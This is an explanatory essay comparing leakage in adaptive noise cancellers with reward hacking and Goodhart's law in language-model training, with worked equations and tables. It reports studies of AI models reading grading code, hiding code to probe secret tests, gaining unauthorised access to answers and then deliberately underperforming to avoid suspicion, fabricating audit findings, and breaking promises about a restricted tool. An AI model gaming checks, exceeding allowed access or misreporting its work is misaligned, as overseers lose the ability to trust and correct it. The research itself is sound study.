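The canceller with a leak of one half shows the same pattern as a hacked reward. The speech has a power of 10 and the noise a power of 1. The table compares the output power, which LMS minimises, with the average squared difference between the output and the true speech.

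| Weight | Output power | Squared difference from the true speech |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 | 1 |
| 0.29 | 7.86 | 0.71 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 1.71 | 0.71 | 7.86 |

As LMS moves the weight from 0 to 1.71, the output power falls all the way. The true error falls slightly and then rises to 11 times its minimum. (At a weight of 1, the error is only a loss of volume.)

Correcting a reward can fail the way the canceller does. If a feature carries both bias and useful content, penalising it removes some of both. Length correction, for example, also penalises good answers that need more words. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes another risk, that penalising what a monitor flags can remove the visible signs of cheating but leave the cheating itself.

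Correlation also drives both kinds of training. LMS removes whatever correlates with the reference, and reinforcement learning adds whatever correlates with the reward. To see why, suppose that each update multiplies the probability π(y) of an answer by

1 + η(R(y) − R̄)

where R̄ is the average reward and η is a small learning rate. Let t(y) be the amount of some trait in the answer, such as its formality. The average amount of the trait then changes by

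η Σ π(y) (R(y) − R̄) t(y) = η Cov(R, t)

where Cov(R, t) is the correlation of reward and trait after subtracting their averages. This is a simple case of the Price equation from evolutionary biology. Formality will spread if formal answers happen to earn more, even if the reward takes no account of formality.

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) demonstrates the effect with a small artificial policy that chooses among 16 actions for each of 512 prompts. The reward depended only on a hidden quality of each action, but the actions also had a trait whose correlation with quality the researchers varied. The trait became more common when the correlation was positive and rarer when it was negative.

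The comparison holds up well so far, but it is weaker on where the fault lies, how the system can affect its score, and how bad the damage can get.

### A faulty input or a faulty objective

An engineer can fix leakage without changing the objective, by keeping speech out of the second microphone. Minimising output power is then the right thing to do. No similar fix works for the robot whose proxy rewards only cleaning the attic. Better sensors would let it clean the attic more thoroughly, but its owner would still have to change the reward to get a clean kitchen.

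This difference is less clear-cut than it appears. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) divides reward hacking into two overlapping groups: cases where the reward itself is flawed, and cases where the reward may be reasonable but a bug or omission in the environment lets the policy bypass the task. For example, a programming exercise may have good tests but leave the expected answers in a readable file. The developer can hide the file and keep the tests, much as an engineer would shield a microphone.

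*AI Finds A Way* calls the boundary between the groups fuzzy, because the reward and the environment together define the task. A canceller therefore differs most from systems whose rewards leave out something important. When the environment is badly built, the remedy is similar, but the policy still has to find the file, which no filter can do.

### What the system can change

A canceller can only subtract what it computes from the reference. It can't move the microphone, interrupt the pilot or change the meter that measures output power. An engineer who knows the two inputs can therefore work out in advance the most the filter could remove.

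A policy can act on the equipment that measures its success. Skalse and colleagues mention a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead learned to fool the reward model by placing itself between the object and the camera. Researchers use the term "reward tampering" for cases where an agent corrupts the process that produces its reward, for instance by interfering with a sensor or with the computer's memory.

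Language models that write and run code have many opportunities of this kind. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) collect several recent cases in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. On some tests, versions of OpenAI's o3 saved partway through training searched for or read the grading program in up to a third of runs. The evaluation organisation METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its trial submissions to extract information about a task's secret tests. Anthropic reported that a Claude Mythos model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

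Among the cancellers, a hearing aid comes closest to a coding agent that can affect its own score, since the hearing aid's output returns to its microphone and changes what the filter learns from. But the hearing aid affects its input only through that one acoustic path, whose effect follows from a few equations, while nobody can list in advance all the ways a coding agent might affect its score.

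### Missing content and counterfeit content

Leakage deletes part of the wanted signal, whereas reward hacking often produces something that resembles the wanted result. Skalse and colleagues cite an experiment in which an evolutionary program was meant to design a circuit that oscillates. The circuit it produced picked up radio signals from the oscillators in nearby computers instead of generating its own oscillating signal.

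Rosu and Wang (2026) report a modern version of this problem in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Claude Haiku 4.5 as an auditor to question other models and uncover bad behaviour. One reward depended on how concerning the findings were, and another on whether the auditor identified a behaviour that the researchers had hidden in the target model's instructions. Under these rewards, the auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings or to state conclusions it hadn't established.

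Results improved when a judge compared two investigations of the same target. Training also had to include targets with nothing hidden in them, to keep false alarms rare. With half of the training devoted to avoiding false alarms, the auditor scored 99.6 for avoiding them and 72.7 for audit quality. The much larger Claude Opus 4.6 scored 68.0 for audit quality.

Testing a system on targets with nothing to find is the reverse of an injection test. To check whether a system invents voices, an engineer would have to give it a recording without one. Some learned denoisers need this test, but a linear canceller doesn't, because it can't make speech out of engine noise. The diffusion model that produced clear but wrong words was not trained by reinforcement learning, so systems trained on proxy rewards aren't the only ones that invent content.

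### How the damage grows

Leakage can do only limited damage in a canceller. A weight of zero would leave the primary input unchanged, so the lowest-power output can't be stronger than that input. The error is the difference between this output and the speech, so its RMS amplitude can't exceed the sum of the RMS amplitudes of the primary input and the speech. Once LMS has reached the Wiener solution, running it longer adds only jitter. A more flexible model may remove more of the speech, up to all of it.

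The damage from a proxy reward need not have a limit. Suppose an answer has two attributes: q, how informative it is, and g, how confident it sounds. A little confidence makes an answer easier to use and too much makes it misleading, but the proxy overlooks the second effect:

proxy = q + g

true value = q + g − g²/2

Training starts from q = g = 0 and can increase either attribute within a budget,

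q² + g² = B²

where B is the distance that training can move the policy. The proxy values both attributes equally, so it is highest when q = g = B/√2. The true value at that point is

√2 B − B²/4

This peaks at 2 when B is 2.83, returns to zero when B is 5.66, and then falls without limit. The last column of the table gives the highest true value training could have reached with the same budget and a correct reward.

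| Budget, B | Proxy reward | True value | Best possible true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.41 | 1.16 | 1.24 |
| 2.83 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 3.20 |
| 5.66 | 8.00 | 0 | 6.08 |
| 8 | 11.31 | −4.69 | 8.44 |

At a budget of 1, optimizing the proxy gets most of the available benefit, and a developer testing the policy then would find little wrong with it. The overlooked term, g²/2, is almost flat near the start, so it hardly affects the first steps of training. This is the extremal kind of Goodhart's law. Manheim and Garrabrant describe a similar case of fitting a simple curve to data where the more complicated terms are too small to notice.

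In the one-weight canceller, the output power equals the true squared error plus S − 2awS. The misleading part, −2awS, changes at the same rate at every weight, so leakage biases LMS from its first update, and an engineer could measure the bias at that point. In the example of the confident answers, the bias is barely measurable until the policy has moved some distance.

If the true value levels off instead of falling as a system trains on a proxy, the extra training is wasted but harmless. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call this the weak form of Goodhart's law, and they call it the strong form when further optimisation does harm. They prove that the form depends on how often the gap between measure and goal is extremely large. The strong form becomes more likely if such gaps are common enough.

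### Over-optimisation in practice

A policy is over-optimised when increasing its proxy reward further lowers its true reward. Measuring this requires a true reward, which developers don't normally have. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) used a second reward model in place of human judges to check the "true" score at every stage.

They measured how far the policy had moved by its KL divergence from the original. This is the average, over the new policy's answers, of the logarithm of how much more likely it is to give that answer than the original was. According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), the true score rose in proportion to the square root of this divergence at first, and then declined. If d is the square root of the divergence, the fitted curve is

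R(d) = d(α − β log d)

where α and β are constants that depend on the reward model's size and training data. Calculus puts the peak at d = exp(α/β − 1). The gain has vanished at about 2.7 times that distance, whereas in the example of the confident answers it vanished at twice the distance of the peak.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same curve fits methods that train the policy directly on people's comparisons, without a separate reward model. GPT-4's judgements served as the true score. A quadratic in d, the same form as √2 B − B²/4, fitted about as well. Correcting for length changed how much quality the policy gained for a given amount of movement, but it did not eliminate over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

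These curves cover only the distances that were measured, so they don't prove that real policies get worse without limit. They also don't yet let a developer calculate when to stop. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* notes that the 2022 experiments found no clear law for the effect of more preference data, and describes accurate laws as a goal for future work.

The decline can also be abrupt. Skalse and colleagues cite experiments in which the true reward collapsed suddenly while the proxy went on rising. One possible reason is that reinforcement learning is slow to spread a rare behaviour. In *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes the training of a language model, a behaviour that appears in a fraction π of answers gains log-weight in each batch in proportion to

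π × (its average advantage)

If a fraction π of answers show a behaviour and earn g standard deviations more reward than the others, their advantage over the average is g(1 − π), and the behaviour's log-weight grows in proportion to gπ(1 − π). For a fixed g, a behaviour that appears in half of the answers gains log-weight 25 times as fast as one that appears in 1% of them. A cheat can therefore stay rare for much of the training and then take over quickly. The LMS algorithm instead makes its largest corrections at the start and smaller ones as it approaches the minimum.

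The Beam developers report that they could more accurately predict how behaviours would spread by combining a behaviour's starting frequency with its advantage under the reward. This is useful for cheats they already know about, but they can't measure a starting frequency for a cheat that never appears in the starting model's answers.

### Models that act on beliefs about their grader

A filter's weights contain no description of the rule that adjusts them, but language models are trained on a great deal of text about how developers train language models. Some models reason about the grader, the program or model that scores their answers. Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards.

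Reward-seeking differs from reward hacking. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026) explains that a model might hack rewards by always skipping difficult tests out of habit, without reasoning about a grader. A reward-seeking model might behave perfectly well as long as it expects the grader to reward good behaviour.

Reward-seeking is difficult to detect when the grader rewards what the developers want, because a model that follows the grader then acts identically to one that follows the developers. Højmark and colleagues therefore changed what the models believed, so that following the grader and following the developers would lead to different behaviour.

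They generated thousands of fictional articles, memos and textbook passages, and trained two copies of a model to predict the text. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded a compact way of building lists in Python, called a comprehension, while users preferred ordinary loops. The other copy's documents said the opposite. The researchers then gave both copies the same programming tasks and calculated

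grader gap = (rate of comprehensions when the grader rewards them) − (rate when users prefer them)

A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. Describing only the grader's preference had not worked, because models inferred that everyone else wanted the same thing. The documents also never showed an AI model acting on these preferences, so a model couldn't copy the behaviour.

To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified which target each version had been trained to please. For another version, which Redwood Research had trained to cheat, the gap was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

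They then tested several stages of an o3 training run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided with the grader more than earlier ones. Their preference between two other authorities, such as users and EU law, changed comparatively little. The training seems to have increased the grader's influence in particular.

Another experiment tested the model's honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a restricted tool, but it couldn't finish its task without that tool. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

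| Version of o3 | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

In each case the documents also said that OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite of what the grader rewarded. The late version's 87% was close to its rate before it saw any documents, so most of the change came from the model keeping promises when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. Such a model could do very well on a test of honesty and still be dishonest elsewhere.

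These results cover a limited range of tasks, come from models without the safety training that a released product would have, and may not apply to every model. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (December 2026) repeated the experiment with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 differs from the original model in too many ways to tell which difference matters, but the result counts against the idea that reinforcement learning always makes a model reward-seeking.

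A canceller's behavior does not depend on what engineers write about it. Two copies with the same weights and inputs produce the same output, even if one is in a laboratory and the other in a cockpit. The weights adapt to a test signal by the same rule as to any other signal, and this adaptation is part of why the PAPER-64 injection test went wrong.

A language model may recognise a test and change its behaviour. When Højmark and colleagues stated the grader's preference in the prompt, some models treated it as a trap. One wrote that it should follow the users because graders would reward that, so its apparent loyalty to users came from the expected reward. This is one reason the researchers used training documents instead of instructions.

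### Why training might favour reward-seeking

A model that has learned to work out what its grader rewards can use that skill on every task, whereas a trick that suits one kind of task earns nothing on the others. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring which parts of training make a trait more or less common. The researchers checked it against real training runs. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, including reward-seeking.

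A simplified calculation shows how training on more kinds of task could favour reasoning about the grader. Suppose a model starts out 1,000 times more likely to use a trick specific to the task than to reason about the grader, and both earn the same reward. Suppose the whole training run adds 10 to the log-weight of any strategy it reinforces throughout. With one kind of task, both strategies gain 10 and the trick stays 1,000 times more likely. With four kinds, each with its own trick, each trick gains 2.5 because it receives a quarter of the training, while reasoning about the grader still gains 10. The odds of reasoning about the grader relative to any one trick improve by a factor of exp(7.5), or about 1,800, so it becomes more likely than that trick.

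*Physics of RL* similarly finds, with another toy model, that enough variety in training can make reward-seeking dominant even when it starts very rare. Both calculations assume that reasoning about the grader works equally well everywhere. In practice this reasoning takes effort and can go wrong, so experiments like those on o3 are needed to find the point at which reward-seeking becomes dominant.

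This prediction is a problem for developers, who usually vary the training tasks to stop a model from relying on narrow tricks. Højmark and colleagues add that varied tasks may also fail to expose a reward-seeking model, since a model that correctly guesses what each grader rewards will score well on every task.

### Goodhart's law as a common explanation

Manheim and Garrabrant say that a Goodhart effect occurs whenever optimisation destroys the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy. The leaking canceller fits this broad definition, so one could argue that all these cases are examples of Goodhart's law and that the differences between them are minor.

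One of Manheim and Garrabrant's cases resembles leakage quite closely. A measure depends on the goal and on another factor that its designer assumed was constant, and an agent improves the measure by changing that factor. In the 1975 argument, the output power depends on the residual noise and on the power of the speech, which the filter can't alter. A leak lets the filter alter it. The match is imperfect because Manheim and Garrabrant class their case as adversarial, since it involves an agent with goals of its own, and LMS has no goals. The reply is still a reasonable way of grouping the failures.

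The law explains much less about any particular failure. It doesn't predict that the canceller's loss will grow as the pilot speaks louder, or that the output signal-to-noise ratio will be the reciprocal of the ratio at the reference. It also doesn't indicate which remedies will carry over from one system to the other.

| Remedy | Leaking canceller | Flawed proxy reward |
|---|---|---|
| Stop training early | Can help, because the weight may pass a better setting on the way | Can help if the true value rises before it falls |
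| Limit how far the system can move | Works well for small leaks | Limits the harm, but also the benefit |
| Clean the input | Makes the same objective correct | Does not change what the reward pays for |
| Test with a known case | Reliable if the test signal takes the real path | Less reliable if the model recognises the test |

Stopping early and limiting movement both mean optimising less, which is the usual advice people draw from Goodhart's law. That advice is wrong for a canceller with a clean reference and slow adaptation, because stopping LMS early would only leave more noise in the recording.
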